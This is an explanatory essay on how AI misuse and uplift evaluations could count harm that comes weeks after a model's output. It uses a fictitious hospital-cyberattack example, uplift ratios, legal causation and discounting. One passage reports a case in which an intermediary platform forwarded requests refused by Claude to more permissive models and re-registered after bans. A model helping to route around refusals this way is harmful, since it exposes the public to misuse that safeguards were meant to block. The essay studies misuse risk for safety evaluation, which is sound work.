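# Counting Delayed Harm in Evaluations of AI Misuse and Uplift

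## What does an uplift evaluation count, and where does delay come in?

AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers evaluate language models for *misuse*, the deliberate use of a system to harm other people. Most of these evaluations end when the model answers, or when a study lasting a few hours or days is over. Someone trying to do serious damage usually needs longer, so the harm may come weeks or months after the evaluation ends. Whether evaluators should count this later harm, and how they could, is unsettled.

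In a fictitious example, a clerk loses his job at a regional hospital and decides to take revenge by shutting down its computer systems. He has no training in computer security. From early March he consults a language model most evenings for six weeks. He asks what such a project would involve, comes back when he gets stuck, and changes his plan on the model's advice. After the last chat in mid-April, he works alone for two months. In mid-June the hospital's systems go down for four days, and several patients miss urgent treatment and suffer lasting injury.

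The *lag* is the time between a model's output and the harm to which it contributed. For the clerk, it is two months counting from his last chat, or more than three if the advice that mattered came in the first week. The *misuse chain* is the series of steps between output and harm: planning, obtaining materials or access, carrying out the work, and the harmful act. All his exchanges with the model over the six weeks form a single *course of use*. The *baseline* is what he could have done with search engines, textbooks and online forums but without this model. *Uplift* is how much the model increased his ability over that baseline. It may be zero even if the transcripts look alarming, because he might have learned the same things elsewhere.

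*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments on people who use AI, lists several conflicting senses of "uplift". The research organisation RAND includes any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute looks at help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for the gain of one model version over another. For misuse, the relevant sense is in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which uses the word to mean how much more harm a user can do with an advanced model than with the conventional tools they already have.

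### Where each kind of evaluation stops

The cheapest evaluations are question benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that a model answers without a human user. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes one with 322 questions on the practical know-how of virology laboratories and another with more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biological research. Evaluators can run the same questions on every new model and compare the scores. But these benchmarks record only the model's answers, so they leave out the back-and-forth of a real project and any steps a person takes along the misuse chain.

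In expert grading, specialists judge a model's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of Google, which asked experts whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Nobody tries to use the answers, so this method also assesses only the text.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to draw harmful output from a model, often with specialists playing the attacker. A red-teamer could act out the clerk's first few evenings and learn more about them than any benchmark would show. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises stop once harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could put it into practice. They add that red-team reports rarely include a baseline. If the red-teamer obtains a usable plan in one afternoon, we still do not know how far the clerk would have got with a search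 engine.

Controlled trials with people address that last point. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "human uplift studies" as tests of whether people can perform malicious tasks better with AI than without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, explains that typically one group has an AI system and a control group has basic internet access. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang cites, novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with internet search alone.

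A larger trial shows how far along the chain this method usually reaches. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with little scientific training write attack plans for scenarios that the researchers supplied. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another group planned for one day without the model, and a third for one day with it. Specialists who did not know which plans the model had helped with then scored the plans for accuracy and completeness and estimated their chances of success. The *observation window*, the period during which a study records outcomes, was therefore at most two days of planning, and the end product was a written plan. In the clerk's case, this would correspond to a weekend in March.

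Some trials go a little further and have participants do harmless practical work, as the research organisation Active Site did in a laboratory. Others record success or failure "after some given time", an option that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) mentions. The practical work represents the middle of the misuse chain, but the trials still cannot observe the harmful act itself.

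Only incident records, which are compiled after a model's release, start from harm that has happened. Two public collections are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that reporting to them is voluntary and that the collections are hard to combine. In a case like the clerk's, the hospital also knows that its systems went down but has no access to the chats, while the company that holds the chats may never learn who attacked the hospital. Unless an investigator connects the two, the attack is recorded as an ordinary computer crime or not at all.

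The trials cover the first days of a project and the incident records cover its aftermath, so neither covers the period from mid-April to mid-June. The length of time a person uses a model also matters. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that one-shot tests pick up little of the regret, dependence or entrenched belief that builds over many conversations. That paper is about harm to users themselves, not misuse, and accumulation differs from lag. A person could act on a single answer half a year later, or consult a model for half a year and act on the evening of the last conversation. The clerk's project involves both accumulation and lag, and a two-day trial would miss them for different reasons.

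### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a standard design with three arms. In one, people work alone, with web search and the other tools they would ordinarily have. In another the AI system does the task by itself. In the remaining arm people and system work together. The central measure is the ratio

U = HAI / H,

where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H the performance of people without it. Suppose that experts score plans from 0 to 100, that people alone average 20, that the system alone scores 45, and that people with the system average 50. Then U = 50/20 = 2.5, so access to the system has multiplied the average score by two and a half.

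The AI-alone arm helps show where the gain comes from. Vaccaro and colleagues define a second ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which compares the joint performance with the better of the two working separately. In the example, S = 50/45, or about 1.1, so the people added little to what the system could do alone. If the system had scored 15 by itself, S would have been 2.5, and evaluators would want to know what happened in the exchange between person and system, and whether more weeks of it would raise the score.

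The published ratios are modest. In the evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues collect, they range from 0.94, in a study with 15 teams that found no significant difference, to 2.5, for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. An OpenAI study with 100 participants found a ratio of 1.15, which was also not significant. All of these are ratios of scores on plans, research questions or other set tasks. A plan that lacks one indispensable step may still score 80 out of 100 and have no chance of working, so doubling the score need not double the probability of success. The probability could also much more than double, if the model supplies the step that people without it leave out.

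A different problem arises when nobody succeeds without AI, because H is then zero and the division has no result. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as U = ∞ and call it a "novel-capability flag": the system has enabled a person to do something he could not do before, which in their view calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This reasoning is sound if the true success rate without AI is zero, but a sample with no successes is weaker evidence. If none of 10 unaided participants succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and even with none of 100 it could be about 3%. Two of the studies in their collection had groups of only ten and eight people. In groups that small, chance could easily produce one success with AI and none without, which would be enough to raise the flag. Vaccaro and colleagues would probably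 accept some false alarms, since they consider overlooking a dangerous model the worse mistake. Even so, the zero applies only to a particular task and time limit. The clerk might have achieved nothing by himself in two days but a good deal in three months.

### Content, ability, expected harm and realised harm

Arguments about misuse often slide between harmful content, increased ability, expected harm and realised harm, and delay affects each of them differently.

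An evaluator can judge whether a text is harmful as soon as the model produces it, but can only tell whether the model has increased a person's ability by comparison with a baseline. The two measures gave different results in the study by Gupta and colleagues. Specialists rated 19% to 69% of the model's instruction as expert-level or better, depending on the weapon category, and a test of content alone would have flagged all four categories. To count as material uplift, the gain over internet search had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only one category met that standard. Amazon, which ran the study, tested a pre-release version of the model and changed it afterwards.

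*Expected harm* is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability, as judged before the harm occurs. Uplift alone does not determine it. Suppose that 100 people like the clerk make an attempt in a given year, that a successful attack does $10 million of damage on average, and that a model raises the success rate from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. Expected damage then rises from $10 million to $30 million. If the rate instead rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, it still triples, but the model adds only $200,000 of expected damage. An uplift trial can at best help estimate the success rates. Estimates of how many people would try and how much damage they would do have to come from elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability assessments measure what a model can do, whereas risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. To estimate risk from capability,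 analysts build risk models that trace the causal path from the model through the user's behaviour to the damage, but they have little historical data on rare and severe harms to use in them.

Developers sometimes take a shortcut and estimate expected harm from the text alone. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a second AI model grades each unsafe response as negligible, low, moderate or high, according to the severity of the content and the likelihood of real-world harm. A response with a grave worst case can be graded negligible if the harm is extremely unlikely. This is a reasonable way to rank thousands of responses, but each grade includes a guess about every later link of the misuse chain, based only on the response.

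*Realised harm* is harm that has occurred. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) makes the same distinction, calling actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". On the first of May, the clerk's project is a hazard and the count of incidents is zero. If he had lost his nerve in June, the count would have stayed at zero, even though the model's advice and his ability would have been the same.

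No trial of serious misuse can ethically observe realised harm. The *International AI Safety Report* compares uplift studies with clinical testing, where a drug goes through a series of increasingly realistic studies before it is sold. That series ends with patients, and if researchers suspect a side effect that takes two years to appear, they can follow the patients for two years. The corresponding last stage for misuse would be an attack on real people. Researchers who watched a real clerk from March onwards would have to stop him before June, so they could never record the outcome they were studying. Computer attacks allow slightly more, because researchers can build a copy of a network and let participants attack it. They might see the copy go down, but they could not observe harm to patients, because no patients would depend on it.

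Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this about their own trial. Nobody carried out the plans, and nobody is permitted to, so they call the specialists' estimates of success "projective rather than empirically grounded". To support the estimates, they compared them with thresholds they derived from known historical attempts. Others hope to use harmless proxy tasks or forecasts from benchmark scores.

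Waiting longer would therefore solve only part of the problem of delay. A longer trial could show whether the clerk keeps going after the first setbacks and whether a control group catches up, but evaluators would still have to infer the last links of the chain from the earlier ones. That inference gets harder as the lag grows, because the clerk may give up, be arrested or find a better source of advice in the meantime. Zhang therefore wants evaluators to specify in advance what sort of attacker a test represents, including how much time that attacker has. The reporting template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also has places for the comparison and the study period. It requires additional evidence for any claim beyond the study's scope, which for a two-day planning trial would include any claim about what happens to a hospital in June.

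## Should a harm count for less because it comes later?

An evaluator who stops counting after two days gives the clerk's attack in June a weight of zero. Lack of money or patience may explain this, but there is also an argument of principle for leaving later harm out:

1. An evaluation of a model should measure what the model does.
2. Harm that comes after the conversation depends on a further act, which a person freely chooses.
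3. A free choice breaks the link between the harm and anyone who contributed to it earlier.
4. So the later harm is not something the model does, and an evaluation should leave it out.

None of this argument's premises is about time, although it looks like an argument about delay. If the argument is sound, it also excludes an attack that the clerk carries out an hour after his first chat. It would make most uplift trials pointless too, since their purpose is to find out what people could go on to do. Some evaluators might accept that and return to grading text, so the premises need a closer look.

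### Measuring what the model does

The premise about measurement has a practical basis. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), points out that a model's behaviour is what evaluators can record reliably before release. The study defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. It separates *process harm*, which manipulation does to the target's reasoning even if it fails, from *outcome harm*, which follows only if the target changes a belief or behaviour in a way that harms them. A manipulative reply is therefore already harmful when the model produces it.

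Misuse has no close counterpart to process harm. The model doesn't wrong the clerk when it explains something to him in March, and the harm to the patients comes in June. Any grade for dangerous text already depends on a guess about what the user will do with it, so a rule against considering later events would remove most of the basis for the grade.

Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulation by its effects on people as well as by the model's behaviour. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, some people discussed a question of policy, finance or health with a model instructed to argue for one side, while a control group read cards with similarly one-sided information. The researchers then asked for everyone's views again and offered them a chance to commit money. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successfully it changed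 people's minds or behaviour, so a count of bad replies would have been a poor guide to the effect. Although participants made their decisions freely, the researchers could still estimate how far the model had influenced those decisions by comparing the two groups.

### Does a free choice break the link?

Nearly all harm from misuse depends on a free choice, but the timing of the choice matters. The clerk decides on revenge before he opens the first chat. The model's advice comes between his decision and the attack, and afterwards he carries on with his plan. A defender of the argument can reply that he chooses again each day, since he could change his mind at any time until June.

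The claim that such a choice breaks the link comes from legal philosophy. The Oxford scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided that the second means to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on this rule in the criminal courts, traces it to the view that two wills cannot control the same act at once, which implies that if the attack is the clerk's own doing, it cannot also be somebody else's.

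In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré explains that "breaking" does not describe a physical gap in the course of events. He says we use the idea of a cause to predict what will happen under given conditions, to explain what did happen, and to attribute an outcome to somebody. The rule about later interventions comes from explanation, where a deliberate act is often the most persuasive thing to cite, and lawyers extend it to attribution. Honoré also gives a reason for limiting attribution, which is that if everyone who made a success possible shared in it equally, a student's exam result would belong as much to her parents, doctor and teachers as to her. These points about explanation and attribution do not justify leaving the teachers out when predicting exam results.

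According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who strongly defended the rule, conceded that it was not a scientific theory and that people can study human behaviour as the effect of causes. The philosopher Joel Feinberg went further and rejected the rule even for attribution. In his view, the more a later act could be expected, the less likely it is to break the link between the earlier contributor and the harm, even if the act is voluntary. Feinberg also considers how strong a push the second person needed. If the slightest prompt would have been enough, most of the explanation lies in that person's own character.

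Feinberg's approach gives a mixed answer in the clerk's case. The model did not put the idea of revenge into his head, which makes the attack more his own. But if he wrote in the first chat that he wanted to hurt his former employer, it was entirely expectable that he would use the advice to do so. Delay matters only indirectly. Two months give him more time to reflect, which makes his act more deliberate, but if people in his position commonly go through with such plans, the delay does not make the act less expectable.

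The idea of a break in the causal chain seems natural because of how people pick out one cause from the many conditions of an event. Summers reviews experiments on this in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* and finds that they support two principles of Hart and Honoré's, which give a special place to abnormal events and to human choices. Asked why the hospital's systems went down, most people would therefore name the clerk and not the model. That is a sensible answer to a question about *the* cause, but an evaluator wants to know whether the model made the attack more likely, and can answer that without choosing between the clerk and the model.

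The philosophical literature on complicity, which is about responsibility for helping with other people's wrongs, supports this separation. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that accomplices contribute causally to a wrong through the acts of the person who commits it. His example is someone who hires a killer. The killer could change his mind after getting the go-ahead, but Gardner compares this to a change in the wind after one throws a ball, which might alter the result without making the throw causally irrelevant. The client has helped to bring about the death, although only the hired man has killed anyone. On Gardner's account, even an abnormal intervening act leaves an earlier causal contribution in place, though it changes whether we may say that the earlier person *caused* the death.

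Gardner is writing about responsible agents. A developer that releases a language model is certainly one, though it is doubtful whether the model itself is. But the causal point does not depend on who is responsible, so the premise about free choice is not a reason to leave harm out of a risk estimate. It may still be a good reason to blame the clerk more than the developer.

### Blame and risk

An example from Honoré shows the difference between assigning responsibility for harm and predicting how much harm will occur. Someone wrongfully blocks a footpath, and a walker who has to take a more dangerous route along a canal falls in. The person who blocked the path raised the probability of such an accident, so it seems fair to hold him responsible. If instead a passer-by deliberately pushes the walker in, we would naturally attribute the injury to the passer-by. Suppose a town council wants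 to know how many people will end up in the canal if the path stays closed. It should count both falls and assaults, and the assaults could add substantially to the total if they are common along the canal.

Someone can contribute to a harm without being blameworthy. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of a 2013 book by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, lists four groups: people with no causal relation to a harm, complicit contributors who are not blameworthy, blameworthy contributors of varying degrees, and people who commit the wrong jointly. A developer that took every reasonable precaution might belong in the second group, even though its model contributed as much to an attack as it would have if the developer had been careless.

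Developers need to judge both expected harm and blame, and they sometimes put the factors for both in one list. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that a third party freely commits with the model's help. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who taught a lockpicking class to the burglar. The factors it lists for weighing a possible harm include probability, severity, breadth and the difference that Claude's help makes, all of which belong in an estimate of expected harm. They also include whether Claude is the proximate cause and how far it is responsible, which bear on blame. The list does not include how soon the harm would come. There may be good reasons to combine the two kinds of factor when guiding a model's conduct. An evaluator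 estimating expected damage should keep them apart, because counting every facilitated harm for less would make a model look safer without preventing any attacks.

Anthropic also recommends imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message, and choosing a reply as one would choose a policy. It adds that some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a million would use the answer to do harm. This approach treats each user's choice as free but still counts the likely results. An evaluator may be able to estimate how many of 1,000 such people would go through with it, even though nobody can say in March whether this particular clerk will.

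### Discounting for time

Someone who accepts all this might still give the June attack less weight simply because it is later. Economists call this attitude *pure time preference*. It is one part of the discount rate that governments apply to future costs and benefits, which economists often write as

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The term ηg lowers the weight of future benefits because the people who receive them will be richer, while δ lowers it only because the benefits come later.

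The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, argues that when a harm occurs does not in itself matter morally. He points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (Compounding at 5% actually gives about 285 million, but that conclusion is about as hard to accept.) He compares discounting for time to caring less about the effects of our acts by some percentage for each yard of distance.

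Parfit accepts that later effects often deserve less weight. They may be less likely, fall on people who are better off, or be cheaper to compensate because money set aside now will grow. But he wants each of these reasons stated and judged separately, since any of them can fail to hold while the discount is still applied. For instance, cheaper compensation is no reason to care less about a harm if nobody will pay it, perhaps because the victims cannot be told apart from people who suffered the same harm for other reasons. The hospital's patients could also go uncompensated if no investigator ever finds the chats.

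Most moral philosophers agree with Parfit that δ should be zero. Mogensen acknowledges this in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, but defends a positive δ by appealing to *agent-relative* reasons, which depend on a person's own relations to others. A mother may put her own child first without believing that the child matters more than other children. Mogensen argues in a talk on the paper that we could similarly be justified in caring more about people nearer to us in time without thinking that a later birth lowers anyone's moral status. Parfit had anticipated this kind of argument. He replied that priority for one's own people does not extend to inflicting grave harm on others, and that a preference based on kinship should level off after some generations, whereas a discount rate keeps reducing the weight given to later people indefinitely.

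The dispute about distant generations has little bearing on a lag of two months. The people who will be in hospital in June are alive in March, and their relation to the developer is much the same on both dates. Discounting at 5% a year would also reduce the weight of a harm by only 0.8% for a delay of two months and 2.4% for a delay of six months. An evaluator would need an annual rate of 6,300% to halve the weight of the clerk's attack over two months. Ending the count after two days removes all of its weight, which no discount rate would do.

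### Discounting for uncertainty

A reduction for uncertainty is easier to justify, and in cases like the clerk's it is much larger. Parfit accepts what he calls a "probabilistic discount rate", but warns that predictions do not become less reliable at a fixed percentage per year. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* does defend a standing rate based on probability, arguing that something outside the decision-maker's model may always intervene. Its rates tend to be lower than the rates at which people actually discount.

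For misuse we can work out roughly what such a reduction would be. Suppose that in every week there is a 3% chance that the clerk gives up or that someone stops him. The figure is only an illustration. If h is the weekly chance of stopping, the probability that the project is still alive after n weeks is

S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ.

About nine weeks pass between his last chat and the attack, and 0.97⁹ is 0.76, so the expected harm judged in mid-April is 24% lower than if he could attack the same evening. This reduction is about thirty times what pure time preference at 5% a year would produce, but three quarters of the harm still counts.

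By the same formula, an AI system could increase risk without teaching anyone anything new. Suppose a project takes 26 weeks with search engines and textbooks, and a model cuts this to 8 weeks by finding the relevant passages faster and spotting mistakes earlier. If each project has a 3% chance of stopping each week, 45% of projects last 26 weeks and 78% last 8. The model therefore raises the share of projects that are completed by a factor of 1.7, although the finished plan is the same.

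| Weekly chance of stopping | Projects alive after 26 weeks | Projects alive after 8 weeks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 92% | 1.2 |
| 3% | 45% | 78% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 6% | 43% | 6.7 |

Suppose 100 people start such a project, one in ten completed attacks succeeds, and each success causes $10 million in damage. At 3% a week, expected damage is about $45 million without the model and $78 million with it. The extra $33 million comes entirely from the time saved. A test that compared only what the two groups knew, or how good their finished plans were, would show no uplift.

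A constant weekly rate is a simplification, because many novices may give up in the first month and those who persist may be unusually determined. If 10% stop in each of the first four weeks and 1% in every week after that, 53% are still going after 26 weeks and 63% after 8. The factor then falls from 1.7 to 1.2, because the model saves weeks in which few people would have stopped. If most arrests instead happen late, when someone has to obtain materials or access, shortening that stage would matter more than the average rate suggests.

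Using a model can also change the weekly chance that a project stops. If encouragement and quick answers lower that chance from 3% to 2%, 59% of projects survive the full 26 weeks instead of 45%, even if the work goes no faster. A model can also raise the chance, because the company that runs it may notice the chats and alert somebody. But the chance would have to rise from 3% to more than 9% a week to cancel the advantage of finishing in 8 weeks. A few developers may monitor accounts closely enough to achieve that, but an evaluator should ask for evidence before assuming it.

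### What a lag makes possible

A delay partly helps the people at risk, because the harm may be prevented in the meantime. The clerk may find another job, or a friend may notice that something is wrong. Routine maintenance may fix the weakness he planned to use, even if the hospital knows nothing about him. Another event may also cause the harm first. Honoré discusses a victim who receives a lethal dose of poison but dies of a wound before the poison takes effect, and lawyers treat the wound as the cause of death. Similarly, if a different gang shuts down the hospital's systems in May, the model's advice to the clerk did not contribute to that damage.

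*LLM Harms* (2025), a taxonomy of the damage language models can do, concludes that harms that follow within seconds call for real-time filters and quick responses, while harms that build up over months or years need longer-term planning. In the clerk's case, either a filter in March or better hospital security in May could prevent the attack. An evaluation that considered only the day of the chat would give no credit for the better security.

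But a delay helps only if someone uses it to prevent the harm. The hospital has no warning, and the clerk has no reason to tell anyone. The developer could close the clerk's account in mid-April, but that would only stop further advice, and the clerk would still have what he had copied to his computer. The AI may have finished helping before anyone outside the conversation knows there is anything to prevent.

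A long lag also delays the warning that an attack provides. Suppose a fault in a model's safeguards lets five people a week obtain similar help. If the first of them attacks within a day, the developer may learn of the fault after only one or two people have received help. If he attacks after nine weeks, about 45 people will have received it, and fixing the fault will not remove the copies they already have. Some of them will give up, and defenders may stop others. Still, an evaluator who counted the delay only as time for prevention would underestimate the risk.

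### Two dates for the same harm

An evaluator could count the clerk's attack at the date of the output or at the date of the harm. Counting it at the date of the output, in spring, means recording the expected harm *ex ante*, which includes the chance that he gives up, is stopped, or fails. That figure would stay the same if he lost his nerve in May, which seems right for judging a model that had already finished helping him. A developer would also have the figure when deciding whether to release the model or strengthen its safeguards.

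Its weakness is that every part is an estimate, and optimistic assumptions about detection could make almost any model look acceptable. Counting realised harm in June, or *ex post*, replaces those assumptions with facts. But those facts come too late to prevent that attack, and may be uninformative when there are few attempts. In the example with the 8-week project, each person who starts has about an 8% chance of success. Even if ten people start, there is a 44% chance that none of them succeeds, so a developer whose model has no known attacks linked to it could have been either careful or lucky.

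For decisions before release, evaluators should use expected harm, enter it at the date of the output, and note the assumed weekly chance of stopping beside it. They should record realised harm separately, at the date it occurs, with the date of the output and the version of the model that produced it. Without those details, an attack in June might count against a model released in May that the clerk never used. Adding the two records together would count the same attack twice, but comparing them can expose a bad estimate. If evaluators expected about eight successful attacks from 100 users and investigators find two, the probability of a count that low by chance alone is less than 2%. Either the estimate was too high, or some attacks have not yet happened or not yet been linked to a chat.

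## What can an interactive system do over weeks that a book cannot?

The clerk could have borrowed a textbook on network security in March instead of consulting a model. The textbook's contents would have been the same after his plan failed, but the model's answers in April depended on what he had tried in March and how it had gone wrong. If that difference matters, his use of the model over the whole period contributed to the attack, and an evaluator who grades one answer measures only a small part of the help he received. Otherwise, the model was just a faster way to look things up, and grading its text captures most of the risk.

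The table compares four sources he might have used, assuming that the chatbot runs on its provider's servers. The last column also assumes that the person asking means to do harm.

| Property | Book | Search engine | Human tutor | Chatbot | Effect on the chance of later harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the answer to the user's situation | No | Partly, through the choice of pages | Yes | Yes, as far as the user describes it | Raises it |
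| Answers follow-up questions | No | Only with more pages | Yes | Yes, at any hour | Raises it |
| Finds the user's mistakes | No | No | Yes, often by watching | Only if the user reports or shows them | Raises it |
| Responds while the work is going on | No | Only to new searches | Sometimes | Yes | Raises it |
| Encourages or discourages | Same text for everyone | Rarely | Either | Either | Either |
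| Makes errors | Same for every reader | Vary by page | Yes | Vary by user and by conversation | Mostly lowers it, but can cause accidents |
| Provider can observe, refuse and change the help | Hardly, once sold | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lowers it, if the provider acts |

The textbook's author could not know which systems the hospital runs, so the clerk would have to work out which chapters apply. A chatbot can start from his description, but he loses the order in which a good teacher would have arranged the subject. Kim, Kosakovsky Pond and MacNeil (2025) studied this trade-off in *Conversations over Clicks* through one learner, Kim, who spent two weeks on an unfamiliar topic in bioinformatics and sent 92 queries to a chatbot built on an older model. The first 51, sent before Kim had a plan, were mostly exploratory, and the long, superficial answers distracted Kim. The other 41 were narrower,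 20 of them about faults in computer code, and the chatbot was much more useful. We cannot tell how common this is from a diary by one person, who is also an author of the paper. But if the pattern holds for misuse, a trial that ends after the first days of planning would measure the model when it is least helpful.

A tutor sitting beside the clerk might notice a skipped step that he never thought to mention, but a chatbot depends on what he types or uploads, and a beginner often doesn't know which detail matters. Science News' *Paging Dr. Google … Dr. GPT is in the house* reports that leading chatbots did poorly when real people asked them for help with a medical problem, and compares writing a good prompt to learning to search the web properly.

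A model that encourages the clerk and helps him past each setback could make him less likely to give up. But a tutor who discovers his plan might talk him out of it or call the police, and a developer can train a model to discourage such plans too.

The last row applies only while the provider controls access. If people can download a model and run it on their own computers, the provider can neither see what they ask nor withdraw the help, much like a publisher that has sold a book.

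### Why one answer is too small a unit

For a book, an evaluator can state the exposure in advance: one group had these pages and another did not. For a chatbot, what people receive depends on how their project is going, and small gains in individual answers can add up. Suppose that a project has k obstacles, that a person must get past all of them, and that p is the chance of getting past each one. The chance of finishing is then

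P = pᵏ.

A hypothetical project has ten independent obstacles. A person with a book has a 0.8 chance of overcoming each one, and a person with a chatbot has a 0.9 chance. A test of a single obstacle would give an uplift ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Over the whole project, 11% of the people with a book would finish, compared with 35% of those with a chatbot, a ratio of 3.2.

This calculation assumes that people get one attempt at each obstacle and that the obstacles are independent. If everyone has time for a second attempt at each with the same odds, 66% finish with the book and 90% with the chatbot, and the ratio falls to 1.4. Persistence can therefore make up for some of what a book lacks. To extrapolate from single answers, an evaluator needs to know how many obstacles there are and how long people keep trying.

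Chat logs from a long project are also easy to misread, because people who are stuck ask the most questions. The clerk may send 10 messages in a week that goes well and 200 in a week when nothing works. An analyst who compared heavy users with light users could therefore conclude that chatbots hinder people. Evaluators can avoid this error by assigning access at random and comparing everyone who had it with everyone who did not, regardless of how much each person used it.

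In a September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described a researcher outside the US who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026). Claude helped with study planning, data analysis, interpreting experiments and writing. Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters for dangerous content, kept the researcher from its more capable models, a kind of restriction that a publisher could not impose on a reader partway through a project. The company estimated that the weaker models had provided only limited uplift, and it banned the accounts.

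The estimate of limited uplift is Anthropic's judgment of its own safeguards. The company also said it could not assert that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). But the case shows why a provider might look at more than single messages. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people rarely ask outright for a weapon and that the threat comes from incremental, specialised help (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). Anthropic counted by research effort, and found about 35 "distinct research efforts" of possible concern in 30 days of activity (Scripps News, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*).

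One provider's logs may contain only part of such an effort. In another case Business Standard describes, users reached Claude through an intermediary platform that forwarded refused requests to more permissive models from other developers. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned under new identities. If the clerk had switched providers in April, neither company would have seen the whole project.

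### Novices with and without models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices much longer than a single exchange to work on tasks, either with several leading models or with the internet alone. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, alternated between the two conditions over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and typically did one longer task in one condition. All tasks were done on a computer, with time limits ranging from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for a virology design exercise. Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

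Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio.

The interim answers are more informative about interaction. Scores in the group with models improved over time on most sets of tasks, while scores in the other group hardly moved. An evaluator who had graded only the first half-hour would have missed part of the gain. Still, 13 hours is much shorter than the clerk's six weeks. Participants could also stop once they had made no progress since the last half-hour mark, whereas a determined attacker might return to the problem the next day.

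The same study contains evidence that the back-and-forth can lower performance. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices using models scored 0.253. The ratio S, which divides joint performance by that of the better of the person or model working alone, was therefore about 0.5. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, S was 0.7. These participants would have scored higher by copying the best model's answers. Testing the model without a human user would have overstated what they could achieve, at least on questions with short, definite answers.

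The opposite happened on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems from many fields. Novices with models scored 0.278, compared with 0.211 for the best model alone, which gives an S of 1.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that repeated exchanges are particularly valuable on less structured tasks. That may be right, but this result is weak evidence for it, because a few participants found questions from the collection online and the researchers ended that part of the study early.

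Models may also help by catching mistakes. Written responses from people with models contained major error corrections more often, by 37 percentage points, although the interval runs from 6 to 67 and another AI model classified the responses. Only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help. More chose explanations or finding information, so asking users what helped may be unreliable.

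The provider's power to refuse seems to have had little effect. In the group with models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Refusal can reduce the risk of later harm, but an evaluator has to check whether it does so for a given model.

### When the advice is wrong

Model errors are an obvious reason to doubt that weeks of conversation lead anywhere, and they can be hard to resist, even for experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with a model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time. They kept it 35% of the time if the wrong advice came with a supporting citation and 92% of the time if it didn't. Citations also made physicians more willing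 to accept correct advice, so the model still helped on balance.

A novice knows less and so is less able to resist the system's claims. A novice could in principle check every claim, but the learner in the study by Kim and colleagues received answers more than six times as long as the questions and described growing tired of verifying them. Kim and colleagues also warn that a reply can seem more credible than it is because it comes quickly and sounds human.

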